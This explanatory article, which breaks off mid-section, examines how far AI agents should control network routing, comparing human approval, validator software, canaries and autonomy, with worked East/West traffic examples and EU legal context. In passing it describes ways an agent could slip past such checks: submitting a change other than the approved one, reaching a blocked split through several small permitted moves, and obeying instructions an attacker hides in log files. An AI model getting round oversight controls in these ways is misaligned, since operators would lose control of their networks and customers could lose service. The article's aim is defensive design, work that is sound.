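# Limiting AI control over network routing

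## How network traffic is steered and who can change its path

Network routing is the process of choosing the path that data takes from one computer to another. In a small office, one router makes the choice. A large online service has to choose, for each customer's request, which data centre receives it, which machine there answers it, and which other companies' networks carry it. Software has made most of these choices for decades. More recently, operators have begun connecting AI agents, which are language models that can call tools, to the systems that report on the network and sometimes to the systems that change it. An agent that can change the network can redirect a company's traffic, including to the wrong place. How much of that power an operator should give an agent depends a good deal on how traffic is steered, which differs from one part of a network to another.

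### Control plane and data plane

Engineers divide a network into planes. The data plane consists of the routers and proxies that forward traffic (a proxy is a program that receives a request and passes it on). The control plane is the software that decides where the traffic should go. Cloudflare's *What is the control plane?* compares the control plane to stoplights and the data plane to cars. *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)* (Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues, 2015), a terminology document from the Internet Research Task Force, adds a management plane, which operators use to configure and monitor the devices. Operators can also use it to set forwarding rules, but they do so rarely and in bulk.

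In traditional networks, each router contains both the control plane, which chooses routes, and the data plane, which forwards packets. Routers work out routes by exchanging messages with each other. Software-defined networking moves the control plane into a separate program, called a controller, which sends instructions to many devices at once. This is convenient, but it concentrates power, because any person or program that can write to the controller can redirect traffic on all of those devices without logging in to any of them.

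### The places where a path is chosen

A hypothetical service receives 10,000 requests a second and runs in two regions. Region East can handle 8,000 requests a second and region West 6,000. On a normal day East receives 60% of the traffic (6,000 requests a second) and West 40% (4,000), so each region has room for 2,000 more. An operator could set this 60/40 split in several places in the network.

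One is a service mesh. Large applications consist of many small programs that call each other, and a mesh is a layer of proxies that carries those calls and can split them by percentage. In Istio's *Traffic Shifting*, a tutorial for one such mesh, the user writes a short text file that gives two versions of a book-review program a weight of 50 each, and submits it with one command. A few seconds later, about half of all page loads show red stars, which only the new version displays. Changing the 60/40 split between East and West would be an equally small edit. Istio keeps the split the same however many copies of each version are running, so engineers can grow or shrink either version without disturbing the traffic. But a destination that has lost half its machines also keeps its full share until something else intervenes.

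A load balancer, which spreads incoming requests over a pool of machines, can move traffic without anyone editing its configuration. Many balancers run health checks, small tests at regular intervals, and drop any machine that fails. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how these checks went wrong during a large cloud outage in October 2025. The checking system brought new machines into service before their network settings had fully arrived. Although nobody had changed the traffic weights, healthy machines failed a test, left the pool, passed the next test and came back. This churn slowed the checks and set off automatic failovers that took more capacity out of service, until engineers disabled those failovers at 9:36 in the morning.

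The traffic split could also be set in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into the numeric addresses that routers use. An operator can store several addresses under one name and give each a weight. According to *Weighted routing*, AWS's guide for its DNS service Route 53, each address's share of the traffic is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. With weights of 1 and 255, the first address gets 1/256 of the traffic, about 0.4%. A weight of 0 normally stops traffic, but if every record with a nonzero weight fails its health check, Route 53 uses the zero-weight records, so a region that an operator has emptied for repairs may start receiving customers again.

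DNS weights also control traffic less precisely than mesh weights, because they apply to DNS answers rather than individual requests. According to AWS's *Managing over 100 weighted records in Amazon Route 53*, Route 53 picks a random answer, in proportion to the weights, each time a resolver sends a query. A resolver is a server, often an internet provider's, that looks up names for many people and stores the answers. One answer can therefore steer many users, so the actual split may differ noticeably from the intended one.

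That storage, known as caching, is why a bad DNS answer can stay in use after it has been corrected. Every record carries a time to live, the number of seconds for which a resolver may reuse it before checking again. *Serving Stale Data to Improve DNS Resiliency* (Lawrence, Kumari and Sood, 2020) revised the official definition and recommended a maximum of seven days. It also allows a resolver to keep using an expired answer when it cannot reach the servers that would supply a fresh one, and suggests holding such answers for one to three days. *Negative Caching of DNS Queries (DNS NCACHE)* (Andrews, 1998) sets out how resolvers remember that a name does not exist. In the October 2025 outage, AWS had corrected its DNS records by 2:25 in the morning, and customers regained access as their stored copies expired, the last of them at about 2:40. With a time to live of one day, recovery could take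 most of a day.

Companies with many branches also have to choose which link each branch should use. A software-defined wide-area network (SD-WAN) connects the sites through a central controller that holds the policy for all of them. In the design Cisco (2020) describes, the router at each site sends a probe down every link once a second and measures packet loss, delay, and jitter (variation in delay). The administrator sets limits for each type of application. Cisco's ready-made class for voice and video allows 2% loss, 45 milliseconds of delay, and 100 milliseconds of jitter. The administrator then names a preferred link and a backup for when no link meets the limits. By default the router bases its decisions on six ten-minute averages, so it does not move calls at every brief disruption.

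A change here means editing a threshold, which is easy to get wrong. In Cisco's *SLA Class List*, which covers the same limits as fields in a data file, the delay limit can be any whole number from 1 to 1,000. Someone who types 450 instead of 45 has written a valid policy that can leave phone calls on a link with far too much delay. Cisco's guide also describes a "strict" setting that makes the router drop traffic when no link is good enough, so switching it on can cut off calls that would otherwise have gone through with poor quality.

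All of this depends on the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which separate networks use to tell each other which addresses they can reach. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, compares BGP announcements to road signs. When Cloudflare's announcements for its public DNS service vanished, internet providers had no route to it, and queries stopped at the provider's edge. Well-set mesh weights don't help an operator if the rest of the internet cannot find its addresses. A BGP change is usually a few lines of routing policy that determine what a router announces and to which neighbours, but its effects extend beyond the company that makes it. *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* (Herdes and Strickx, 2026) reports that an error in automated policy configuration caused one Cloudflare router in Miami to announce routes it should have kept to itself. For 25 minutes, traffic belonging to outside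 networks was routed through Miami, and the router's filters dropped some of it.

### How automation writes a change

Most large operators keep a source of truth, a database that records how the network is meant to be configured, and use programs to apply its contents to devices instead of typing routing changes into each one by hand. In Cisco's design, an administrator defines a policy in a management system, which passes it to the controller. The controller pushes the relevant parts to the routers at each site, which enforce them.

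AWS runs a longer chain with less human involvement. Its database service, DynamoDB, has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, too many to edit by hand. A program called the DNS Planner monitors the health and spare capacity of the load balancers and regularly produces a plan, a list of load balancers with weights. Three independent copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, pick up the newest plan and write it into Route 53. People built the chain and monitor it, but no one approves individual plans. The October 2025 outage began when unlucky timing between two Enactors left DynamoDB's main address in the region with an empty record. The automation could not repair the record, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

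Someone can change a path by editing the source of truth, giving the planner a false health reading, instructing the controller directly, or logging in to a device. The last two methods make the live network differ from its source of truth, a mismatch called drift.

### Rules, optimisers and AI agents

The programs in that chain work in different ways. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of network automation into three eras, and software from each is still in use. The oldest software uses fixed rules and scripts that take a set action when a condition holds. Next came optimisers, which calculate a good setting from a stated goal and known limits, and data-driven controllers, which learn one from past traffic. The newest systems use language models to interpret what an operator wants, gather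 evidence and draft changes. Zhang and colleagues caution that newer methods are not always better. For some tasks, an optimiser is easier to audit than a learned policy and keeps to its limits more reliably.

The difference shows when something goes wrong in the invented service. Suppose East slows down. Its machines still answer, but customers wait longer.

A fixed rule does nothing if East still passes its health checks. If East fails them, the rule removes East and sends all 10,000 requests a second to West, which has capacity for only 6,000.

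An optimiser uses each region's capacity to limit how traffic can be split. West can handle 6,000 of the 10,000 total and East can handle 8,000, so West's share must stay between 20% and 60%. The optimiser might raise West's share to 60%, but no further. This works only if the capacity figures are accurate. If the slowdown has cut East's real capacity below 4,000 unnoticed, no split can serve everyone, and a program still using the old figure of 8,000 will present an unworkable split as valid.

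An AI agent works more like an on-call engineer. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "agentic" for systems that maintain state across steps, select tools and carry out multi-step plans, possibly with a person approving some of the steps. In its example, which is close to the one here, a service slows down after a software update, and the agent looks up recent changes, runs a few queries and proposes a remedy such as shifting traffic. In the invented case, the agent reads the dashboards, finds East slow and West healthy, and proposes sending 20% of traffic to East and 80% to West. Shifting traffic to West is sensible, but 80% is 8,000 requests a second and West can handle only 6,000. Slow service affected 60% of customers before the change, and afterward 80% would depend on a region carrying a third more than its capacity,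 while East, the larger region, would receive only 2,000 requests a second. The proposal looks normal because the two percentages add up to 100, but a program that checked the resulting loads against each region's capacity would reject it.

Whether that mistake reaches customers depends on what the agent has permission to do. Bilal and colleagues describe each level of autonomy *k* as

$$A_k = (T_k^{\text{read}},\ T_k^{\text{write}},\ G_k)$$

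where the first term is the set of tools that only read, the second is the set of tools that can change things, and *G* is the set of checks that the agent cannot bypass. How clever the model is appears nowhere in the formula. At the bottom is an assistant that looks things up. In the middle are agents that draft changes for others to apply, and at the top is a controller that continuously submits changes and verifies the results. Zhang and colleagues draw the boundary more tightly. In their definition of the language-model era, the authority to execute a change stays outside the model altogether, with controllers, verification and approval processes. The two surveys therefore differ over whether an agent that acts alone is the far end of the present practice or a departure from it.

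### Why a wrong route spreads so fast

Companies usually release new software in stages. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, sends a new version first to its own employees and then to growing percentages of customers, starting with those on free plans, and an anomaly at any stage can trigger an automatic reversal. Configuration changes used to skip these stages. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a new DNS record or security rule reached 90% of the company's servers within seconds. Two faulty changes went out this way in late 2025. The first disrupted the network for about two hours and ten minutes, and the second cut off 28% of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes. Neither was itself a routing change, but both used the same fast channel that carries DNS changes. In 2026 Cloudflare reported that most of its internal configuration changes now roll out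 gradually too, with automatic reversal.

Both faulty changes were made quickly because they were part of efforts to keep ahead of attackers. An operator who slows every change also delays the urgent ones.

BGP is designed to spread changes quickly, and no single company can make it roll them out in stages. In 2011 measurements for the research blog of Europe's internet registry, Vasco Asturiano found that a new route became visible to half of the networks he observed in just under ten seconds. Withdrawing a route took longer. A router that loses a path looks for another and, if it finds one, tells its neighbours, so routers can keep announcing alternative paths to the withdrawn addresses until none are left. APNIC's *Ephemeral leaks and automated BGP route leak detection* (2026) graphs an outage at the Australian operator Optus in which one block of addresses took more than 20 minutes to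 disappear from the observed routing tables. Sometimes a router misses the withdrawal and keeps the route, a problem covered in Cloudflare's *BGP zombies and excessive path hunting* (2025). Because a mistake can spread in seconds and take minutes or longer to remove, BGP is poorly suited to software that acts first and corrects later.

A routing mistake can also harm programs that work correctly. A wrong traffic weight can flood a healthy copy of the book-review program with requests, as the 20/80 split would flood West, and engineers who look at West will find nothing wrong with its code.

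### Gates, canaries and autonomous paths

Operators have two main ways to slow down a bad change. A change gate is a step that a proposed change must pass before it reaches the live network, such as approval by a person or by a validator, a separate program that accepts or rejects the change. A canary is a first rollout to a small share of traffic, sites or devices, which the operator watches before going wider. Widening the rollout is called promotion, and returning the network to its earlier state is called a rollback. Both methods aim to limit the blast radius, which is how much traffic or how many devices a bad change can harm. The DNS weights of 1 and 255 would make a canary of 0.4%, but that would add too little load to West to show that the full shift would overload it.

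An autonomous path is any way in which software can alter live routing without a person deciding on that change. Most large networks had them long before language models. Examples include Amazon's health checks, its Planner and Enactors, and a branch router that moves phone calls to the backup link. An AI agent with no password for any router still has an autonomous path if it can edit the source of truth and a pipeline deploys whatever is there. To know what an agent controls, an operator has to trace where its output goes as well as check its permissions.

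People who run and study networks disagree about how much control over routing an AI agent should have. Some think a person should approve every change AI proposes. Others would have separate software decide, after checking each proposal against the state of the network and the operator's rules. Supporters of canary-only autonomy would let AI apply a change to a small share of traffic on its own, but not decide whether to extend it to more. The most permissive view is that AI may make routine changes everywhere on its own, within limits that people set.

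## The view that a person should approve every change AI proposes

Large companies had people approve network changes long before AI agents wrote any. In *Agentic AI and NetDevOps* (2025), Carofiglio, an engineer at Cisco, describes the usual process. An engineer opens a ticket, drafts the change, assesses its impact and plans the tests and the rollback. Colleagues review it, and a committee called the change advisory board decides whether it may go live. The process takes three weeks or more. Supporters of human approval would let AI do much of this work, as long as a person still makes the decision.

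Their main reason is that AI's mistakes are hard to recognise. GÉANT, which runs the network linking Europe's research and education networks, warns in *AI agents in network orchestration* that when a model invents a value or misreads the situation, the result can look "plausible while being operationally wrong". The 20/80 split that would overload West is this kind of mistake, and one such edit can cut off many users. Phillips's opinion piece *From automated response to reasoning* (2026) puts the average cost of downtime at $15,000 a minute and argues that engineers need visibility, checkpoints and control over what AI does in production.

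An engineer may also know things that no dashboard shows, such as a colleague's plan to take a third of West's machines offline that evening. An agent without that information could reason perfectly and still propose a harmful change. Better models would not fix this unless companies also recorded such plans where the agent could read them.

The other reason is responsibility. After an outage, customers and regulators want an explanation, and the company can use the approval record to identify someone who saw the change and could have refused it. This argument would hold even if AI made fewer mistakes than engineers do. But approvers can only answer for what they had the time and information to judge. Someone who clicks through 200 changes a day has mostly formal responsibility for them. Whether reviewers notice errors is a separate, empirical question.

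Many companies are already moving away from this position. Infobae's *El 84% de las empresas esperan gestionar sus redes* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,000 IT and network managers by the research firm Omdia and Cisco, which sells AI tools for running networks. Almost a quarter were comfortable with fully autonomous operation and no human supervision. The rest were not, but supervising an agent is much looser than approving each change. ITmedia's *ネットワーク運用、AIにどこまで任せる？* reports that about half of the respondents already run agents that act on live networks, and that companies delegate tasks such as changing traffic paths.

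### From proposal to live change

Approval protects the network only if the agent has no other way to change it. The workflow therefore starts by giving the agent an account that can read dashboards, configurations and recent changes but cannot write to them or to the source of truth. Filiposka (2026), in *Guarded Agentic AI Approach for Network Automation and Orchestration*, sums up the principle as "AI should propose, not execute". Read-only access also limits what an attacker can do. Someone who hides instructions for the agent in a log file might get it to propose a bad change, but a person would still have to approve it.

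In the East/West example, the agent reads that East is slow and proposes a change in a short text that shows the old and new settings: East from 60 to 20, West from 40 to 80. The engineer on duty sees the predicted effect and the rollback, which is to restore 60/40, on the same screen.

| | Capacity (requests a second) | Now (60/40) | First proposal (20/80) | Second proposal (45/55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
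| East | 8,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 4,500 |
| West | 6,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 5,500 |

The engineer can see the problem from the predicted loads, but could not from the difference alone. The engineer rejects the proposal and tells the agent to keep West below 6,000. The agent then proposes a 45/55 split, which takes a quarter of the load off East and leaves West at 92% of its capacity.

The predicted loads should come from a separate program, because an agent that overlooked West's capacity when it chose the split could overlook it again when it describes the effect. The design Carofiglio presents uses both kinds of prediction. A language model writes an impact assessment, and for one firewall change it predicted minimal downtime and a negligible effect on performance. Another agent runs tests on a digital twin, a software copy of the network, with tools that calculate which traffic would get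 through. In a demonstration, the tests showed that the first version of a firewall rule had the wrong netmask, the part that sets how many addresses a rule covers, and a second version corrected it. A reviewer has good reason to trust those tests more than the written assessment.

When the engineer approves 45/55, the system records a fingerprint of the proposal, which is a short code calculated from the text. Changing any character of the text changes the code. The program that applies the change recalculates the fingerprint and stops if the two differ. Without this check, an agent could show the engineer one change and submit another, even accidentally, because language models often produce slightly different text when they write the same thing twice.

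The approval also has to lapse if the network changes. Suppose the engineer approves the proposal at 14:00, but a colleague sets the split to 50/50 before the program applies it at 14:20. The program finds that East's weight is no longer 60, so it stops and requests a new proposal.

Changes in traffic are harder to handle. At 10,000 requests a second, the new split sends 5,500 to West. At 11,000 it would send 6,050, which is over the limit. Traffic fluctuates constantly, so an approval that lapsed at every change would be useless, and the engineer has to approve a range. The approval might last 30 minutes and apply only while total traffic stays below 10,500 requests a second and West keeps its full capacity.

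The deployment program then applies the change through its own separate account, which can write to the network and accepts only proposals with a valid approval. The agent cannot use this account. The records list which agent proposed the change, who approved it and when the program applied it.

Filiposka recommends preparing the rollback before applying the change, so nobody has to work it out during an outage. But the old settings may no longer suit the network. If East has become much worse in the meantime, a return to 60/40 would send 6,000 requests a second to a region that can no longer serve them. If the operator sets the split in DNS, cached answers will also delay the return.

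### The GÉANT trial

GÉANT tested this approach on the small task of adding a VLAN to a network port or removing one, and Filiposka presented the work in Madrid in March 2026. A VLAN is a numbered virtual network that shares cables and equipment with others. The team used the NetBox database as the source of truth and n8n, a program that runs steps in a fixed order, to manage the workflow. A user might type a request to add VLAN 40 to a particular port on a lab router.

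Even attaching VLAN 40 to a port in NetBox requires several lookups. The agent has to find the internal record numbers NetBox uses for the port and the VLAN, and check which VLANs the port already carries. A VLAN's record number is usually different from the VLAN's own number, so if the agent loses the record number and sends 40 instead, it may attach some other VLAN to the port, and the request will look normal.

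These chained lookups were the most unstable part of the workflow. The agents made them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for language models to call outside tools. GÉANT found that when one call depended on the result of another, an agent could lose track of earlier results or choose an unsuitable next step. Filiposka also saw agents get stuck calling tools over and over. The team got more stable results by splitting the work among smaller agents, two of which did the lookups.

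The team had also tried a single agent that did everything. It could read NetBox, change a port and undo the change. It was instructed not to make a change before the user approved, and it checked for approval by searching the conversation for a line marked as an approval token, so a language model with write access was checking its own permission. Filiposka judged that this version worked in controlled demonstrations but that its stability in production was hard to ensure.

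Better prompts reduced some errors, as did a structured output parser, which checks whether an answer has the required form. But a parser that requires a whole number will accept 40 even if 40 is the wrong record. The models still invented values even though the team had set their temperature to zero, which makes their answers as predictable as possible.

The team therefore gave the critical steps to ordinary code. Fixed workflow steps put the agents' answers into a standard form and checked that the VLAN, the router and the port existed and that the port accepted tagged VLANs. They also checked whether the VLAN was already on the port. The workflow then waited for the user to approve the change in a chat and applied it through a direct call to NetBox, because the agents' connection was read-only. The language models still interpreted the request, looked things up and checked the result.

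That last job is a weak point because the decision to roll back then depends on how a language model interprets the result. Filiposka's prompt reduces the risk by telling the agent to retry a failed check up to three times and then report the change as unverified.

The trial is good evidence of where such workflows break but weaker evidence of how often, because GÉANT and Filiposka describe the faults without counting them. They also used openly available models, including Qwen2.5 from 2024, and the strongest models of late 2026 handle long chains of tool calls much better. The agent that verified the change checked NetBox rather than the router, so it could confirm that the database was correct but not that traffic still flowed. The person who requested the change also approved it, which can catch an agent's misunderstanding but not a mistake in the request itself. GÉANT advises engineers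 to begin with a narrow task that is easy to understand, check and reverse.

### SD-WAN tools that recommend a path

Commercial products have offered a similar arrangement for several years. Cisco's Predictive Path Recommendations, which uses a ThousandEyes tool called WAN Insights, suggests which links an organisation's sites should use. Mohanty (2024) explains in *Closed Loop Automation in SDWAN via ThousandEyes* that the software analyses the past performance of every active link at a site and calculates a quality score. If it forecasts that another link would serve an application better than the current ones, it recommends that link.

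An operator sees each recommendation as a card. ThousandEyes' *WAN Insights Introductory Tour, Part 1* shows one for an office in Bad Homburg, Germany, where poor voice quality affects 12 users. The recommendation is 224 days old. Under the workflow above, an operator would find it hard to justify approving it without recalculating the forecast.

ThousandEyes' *Applying WAN Insights Recommendations* describes how an operator applies a recommended change. The operator clicks to request the change, opens it in Cisco's analytics tool and clicks Apply. A screen shows the existing policy beside the recommended one, and nothing changes until the operator clicks Activate. ThousandEyes calls this applying a recommendation "automatically", but it takes several clicks by someone with administrator permissions. The operator can also apply or reverse several recommendations in bulk, which makes it easier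 to approve changes without reading each one.

Cisco has long suggested that people might eventually not need to approve each change. When the tool launched, a Cisco executive quoted in ITPro's *WAN Insights is Cisco’s first foray into predictive network intelligence* said that path selection should probably be "eventually, fully automated". In a datasheet, Cisco (2023) promised closed-loop automation, in which software acts on its own measurements, for August of that year. Mohanty's presentation listed the feature as available but described it as a policy change "at the click of a button". A Cisco FAQ goes further, stating that the product can carry out corrective actions automatically.

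The documented procedure still depends on a person, but a customer could automate that person's role. Cisco's *Apply recommendation to a centralized policy* (2025) describes a command that lets other software apply a recommendation, so a short script could apply every new recommendation without a person's approval.

Cisco's 2026 announcements are ambiguous about whether a person must approve each change. In a February press release, Cisco (2026) advertised agents that keep "autonomously tuning" network paths, with a disclaimer that many of the features were still in development. A Cisco (2026) blog post about the same launch described Predictive Path Recommendations as a feature that suggests changes. In BizTech's *Cisco Pushes AgenticOps Vision to Help IT Teams Manage AI-Era Networks* (2026), Cisco's Joe Vaccaro said that the company's newer agents suggest an action and can take it automatically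 if the customer wants. Cisco therefore seems to sell automatic action as an option, while path recommendations still need a person's approval unless the customer automates them.

When the operator clicks to approve, they approve a policy, and the branch routers still control each movement of traffic under it. A rule that a person must approve every change therefore has to define "change". In practice it usually means a change to the settings, and the routers remain free to act within them.

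### What European law requires

European Union law requires human oversight of some AI systems and careful change management from companies that run important parts of the internet, but it does not generally require a person to approve each routing change.

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on systems that it classes as high-risk, including AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Requiring a person to approve each change could satisfy this, but so could letting an agent act by itself while an engineer watches and can intervene.

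Most routing agents probably fall outside this category. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, describe safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function, such as a fire alarm control system in a cloud computing centre. An agent that divides traffic between East and West to keep pages loading quickly does not fit that description well. The boundary may become clearer, since the law firm Paul Weiss reports that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

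These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for this category, which covers critical infrastructure according to National Law Review, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product safety law, such as machinery.

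DNS and cloud providers already have more direct obligations under the European Union's implementing regulation for NIS2, its main cybersecurity directive. The regulation also covers data centres, content delivery networks and companies that manage IT for others. Providers must have procedures for changes to software, hardware and configuration. They must document each change and, as far as their own risk assessment requires, test it and consider its potential impact before making it. If an emergency prevents them from following the procedure, they must record the result of the change and why they could not follow the procedure. The rule on changes does not mention a human approver, so a company could meet it with automatic tests and good records. The human approval workflow would produce most of those records.

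The regulation also defines when an outage is serious enough to report. For a cloud service, one threshold is limited availability for more than an hour that affects more than 5% of its users in the EU, or more than a million of them if that is fewer. If the invented service were a cloud provider and the 20/80 split went live, West would receive 2,000 more requests a second than it could handle, which is a fifth of all traffic. If those requests failed and the failures were spread evenly across users, the provider would pass the 5% mark and have an hour to fix the problem before it had to report the outage. The company must report it whether an engineer or a program approved the split.

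## The view that separate software should check what AI proposes

The engineer rejected the 20/80 split by comparing West's predicted load with its capacity, and a program can make that comparison for every proposal, at any hour. People who want a validator to decide on AI's changes expect language models to keep making plausible mistakes, so they want separate software to block bad changes, whichever model proposed them. The operator then doesn't need to know how reliable the model is. Even if the model is careless, or an attacker has planted instructions in its logs, the validator should reject the bad changes and the network should keep working.

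Bilal and colleagues call a layer of separate checking software a "verification wall". They point out that engineers had tools for testing network configurations long before language models could write any. Designers of AI systems have been slow to use these tools. *Network Self-Configuration based on Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (Lira, Caicedo and Da Fonseca, 2025) compares ten systems that use language models to configure networks. Only two, one of them the paper's own, verified a configuration before deploying it.

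### A rulebook for agents on routers

Smith and Palin (2026) set out detailed rules for such a layer in *Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management*. Both work at Arrcus, a networking company. Their document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. They submitted it as individuals and the IETF has not adopted it, so it has no official standing. The March 2026 text seems to be the only version, and it had expired by the end of September.

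In one design, the agent is a program with direct access to a router. When a measurement looks abnormal, the agent sends a description to an outside language model, which returns a proposal in a fixed format. The model cannot log in to the router or run commands on it. Ordinary code tests the proposal, and only proposals that pass reach the part of the agent that changes settings.

Suppose a link goes down because someone has switched off a port, and the model proposes switching it on again. The code looks for that action in a registry, a list the developers fixed in advance, and discards any action not on it. The operator also keeps lists of allowed and blocked actions, and an action on both is blocked. Each action has a risk rating. Refreshing routes is rated low, switching a port on or off medium, and changing a routing metric (a number that makes a path more or less attractive) high.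 The default ceiling is medium, so the port can be switched on automatically, but a metric change would need a person's approval.

The proposal must name exactly one target, so the model cannot switch on every port at once. The code then counts recent actions. By default it allows five an hour in total and three a day on any one target, and Smith and Palin advise against raising these limits above 20 an hour and five a day. The counts come from the permanent log, so restarting the agent does not reset them. The code also checks whether the network is reconverging, meaning that routers are still working out new paths after a disruption. It stops all changes if one round of measurements includes two or more critical alarms of the relevant kinds, because an automated change then could interfere with the network's own recovery.

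If the proposal passes, the agent saves the port's current state, switches the port on and takes new measurements. If the link has not improved, the agent restores the saved state and alerts a person.

These rules limit the harm a bad action can do, but they do not show that an action is good. If a technician had switched off the port to work on the cable, the proposal would still pass every test.

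The draft is stricter on routing than its title suggests. It bans all changes to routing policy, the rules that decide which routes a router accepts and announces, and no operator setting can lift the ban. Metric changes need a person's approval by default. The agent also can't change anything on the router until the operator enables repairs and turns off dry-run mode. Even then, under the default risk ceiling, it can revive a port or reset a connection but cannot steer traffic by itself. Smith and Palin's position on where traffic should go is therefore close to that of people who want human approval. Their draft also excludes systems that work only from a central management station, so it probably wouldn't cover an agent that edits the East/West split through the mesh's controller.

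Some of the limits allow more than they appear to. A limit of five actions an hour per agent allows 5,000 actions an hour in a network of 1,000 routers that each run their own agent. The draft's example range for the cost of a link in OSPF, a common routing protocol, is 1 to 65,534, which is every valid value except one with a special meaning. Unless the operator narrows the range, the code will accept a cost of 60,000 from a model that should have written 60.

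### Working out where packets would go

Other tools calculate where packets would travel if a change went live. Batfish, an open-source program that Fogel and colleagues introduced in 2015, does this without touching the live network. It reads all the routers' configuration files, translates each manufacturer's format into a common one, and simulates the messages the routers would exchange until the routes stop changing. This produces a forwarding table for each router, which lists where that router would send packets for each destination.

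An engineer can then test the tables for properties that the network should always have. Reachability means packets can get from one place to another, such as from every branch office to the payment service. Isolation means they cannot, as when a visitor on the guest Wi-Fi has no path to the payment database. A waypoint is a device that traffic must pass through, usually a firewall. Batfish analyses whole sets of packets together and can cover every address and port, while a test packet covers only one combination. When a property fails, Batfish gives an example packet that breaks it.

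Suppose the agent finds East slow and proposes a one-line change that routes one branch's traffic straight to West. The old path ran through a firewall and the new one goes around it, though every page would still load. A reviewer who read only that line could easily miss the bypass, but the waypoint test would fail and show the path a packet would take.

Lira and colleagues prefer this kind of analysis to testing a configuration in a traffic simulator, which takes a lot of computing and gives no formal guarantee. A simulation tests the configuration only on the traffic included in it.

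Someone still has to write the properties down, which can be most of the work in an old network. *MeshAgent* (Zhou, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) reduces this effort by extracting the properties from sample requests and encoding them as constraints. These guide the language model as it writes and are then used to check its output. This makes it easier to adapt a model to a new network, but a property that is missing from the samples may not become a constraint.

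A network can also pass the tests before and after a change but break during it, which Bilal and colleagues consider the harder problem. Suppose router A reaches West through router B, and the new configuration has B reach West through A. Both arrangements work. But if B switches a few seconds before A does, A sends packets to B and B sends them back until A switches too. Smith and Palin's agent is not allowed to attempt changes in which later steps depend on earlier ones, partly because it cannot reliably handle a sequence that fails halfway.

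The 20/80 split would pass all of these tests because every customer could still reach West. Batfish works out where packets can go but does not account for how many there are.

### Checks in the mesh and in DNS

Where a path depends on a weight or a DNS record, an operator can check changes as they enter the system. Istio usually runs on Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines. A new traffic split goes to Kubernetes' central server, which can apply admission rules before storing it. These rules can compare old and new settings, so an operator could reject any edit that moves more than 10 percentage points of traffic. The 20/80 split moves 40 points, so the rule would block it. The rule applies equally to engineers, AI agents and deployment pipelines, as long as their changes go through that server.

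However, the 10-point rule rejects the split only because the change is too large, without checking whether West can handle the traffic. It would refuse the same move at night, when total traffic might be 3,000 requests a second and West could easily take its share. An agent could also reach 20/80 by making four permitted moves of 10 points each, a minute apart.

The operator also has to decide what happens when the program that evaluates the rule is down. Kubernetes can either reject changes until the program returns or let them through unchecked. Smith and Palin would reject them. In their design, if the code cannot read its log of past actions, it treats the agent as having used up its limit. Rejecting changes is safer for AI proposals, but in a mesh it could also delay an engineer's urgent repair.

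octoDNS, an open-source tool that began at GitHub, keeps DNS records in text files. Before applying a change, it works out how the files differ from the live records. By default it stops if a plan would update more than 30% of the records in a zone, or delete more than 30%, unless someone forces it to continue. An agent that accidentally emptied a file would run into this limit. An agent that changed the weights for one name would not, because that is a single record, or 0.5% of a zone with 200.

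AWS's Route 53 Application Recovery Controller lets an operator set up an on/off failover switch for each region, which controls whether DNS sends customers there. A safety rule can require at least one switch in a group to stay on, so neither an agent nor an engineer can turn off both East and West. Another type of rule adds a master switch that must be on before anyone can change the switches it covers. But the first rule still lets someone turn off East alone, which sends all 10,000 requests a second to West.

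All of these checks use something easy to count, such as records, switches or percentage points, as a stand-in for harm. They are easy to run and stop gross accidents, but they don't test whether West can carry the load.

### The capacity check

A validator that does this needs little more than multiplication. If *s* is a region's proposed share of the traffic, *T* the total traffic, *C* the region's capacity and *m* the fraction of capacity that the operator wants to keep in reserve, the validator accepts a split only if every region satisfies

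$$s \times T \le (1 - m) \times C$$

With no reserve, the validator rejects the 20/80 proposal because it gives West 0.8 × 10,000 = 8,000 requests a second, which exceeds West's limit of 6,000. The 45/55 proposal passes. With a reserve of 10%, West's limit falls to 5,400, and the 45/55 split that the engineer approved would fail because it gives West 5,500. The agent would have to propose 46/54.

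| Total traffic (requests a second) | West's permitted share, no reserve | West's permitted share, 10% reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20% to 60% | 28% to 54% |
| 12,000 | 33.3% to 50% | 40% to 45% |
| 13,000 | 38.5% to 46.2% | none |

The program can repeat the calculation with current traffic just before it applies a change, so its approval does not need the expiry time and traffic range that a human approval needs.

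The bottom right cell is a problem because a validator that can only refuse will leave the network as it is when no split passes, on the assumption that doing nothing is safe. Smith and Palin defend that assumption as a general rule, because a missed repair usually does less harm than a wrong one. But suppose East loses most of its machines and can handle only 3,000 requests a second while it receives 6,000. The two regions can now serve only 9,000 together, so no split of the 10,000 requests passes. A 40/60 split would still cut the overload on East from 3,000 requests a second to 1,000, while putting West exactly at its limit. A better rule would compare the overload before and after the change and accept a proposal that reduces it without creating a new overload elsewhere.

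### Checks in daily use

Meta has run language-model agents alongside checks like these for two years. *Intent-Driven Network Management with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), presented at the networking conference SIGCOMM, describes the system, called Confucius. Meta's engineers have used this framework to build more than 60 network management applications. Confucius divides work among several agents and represents each task as a directed acyclic graph, a flow chart without loops in which each step feeds later ones. For moving traffic, the steps might be to read the load, draft a change, test it and apply it. Because the steps are explicit, engineers know where a check belongs.

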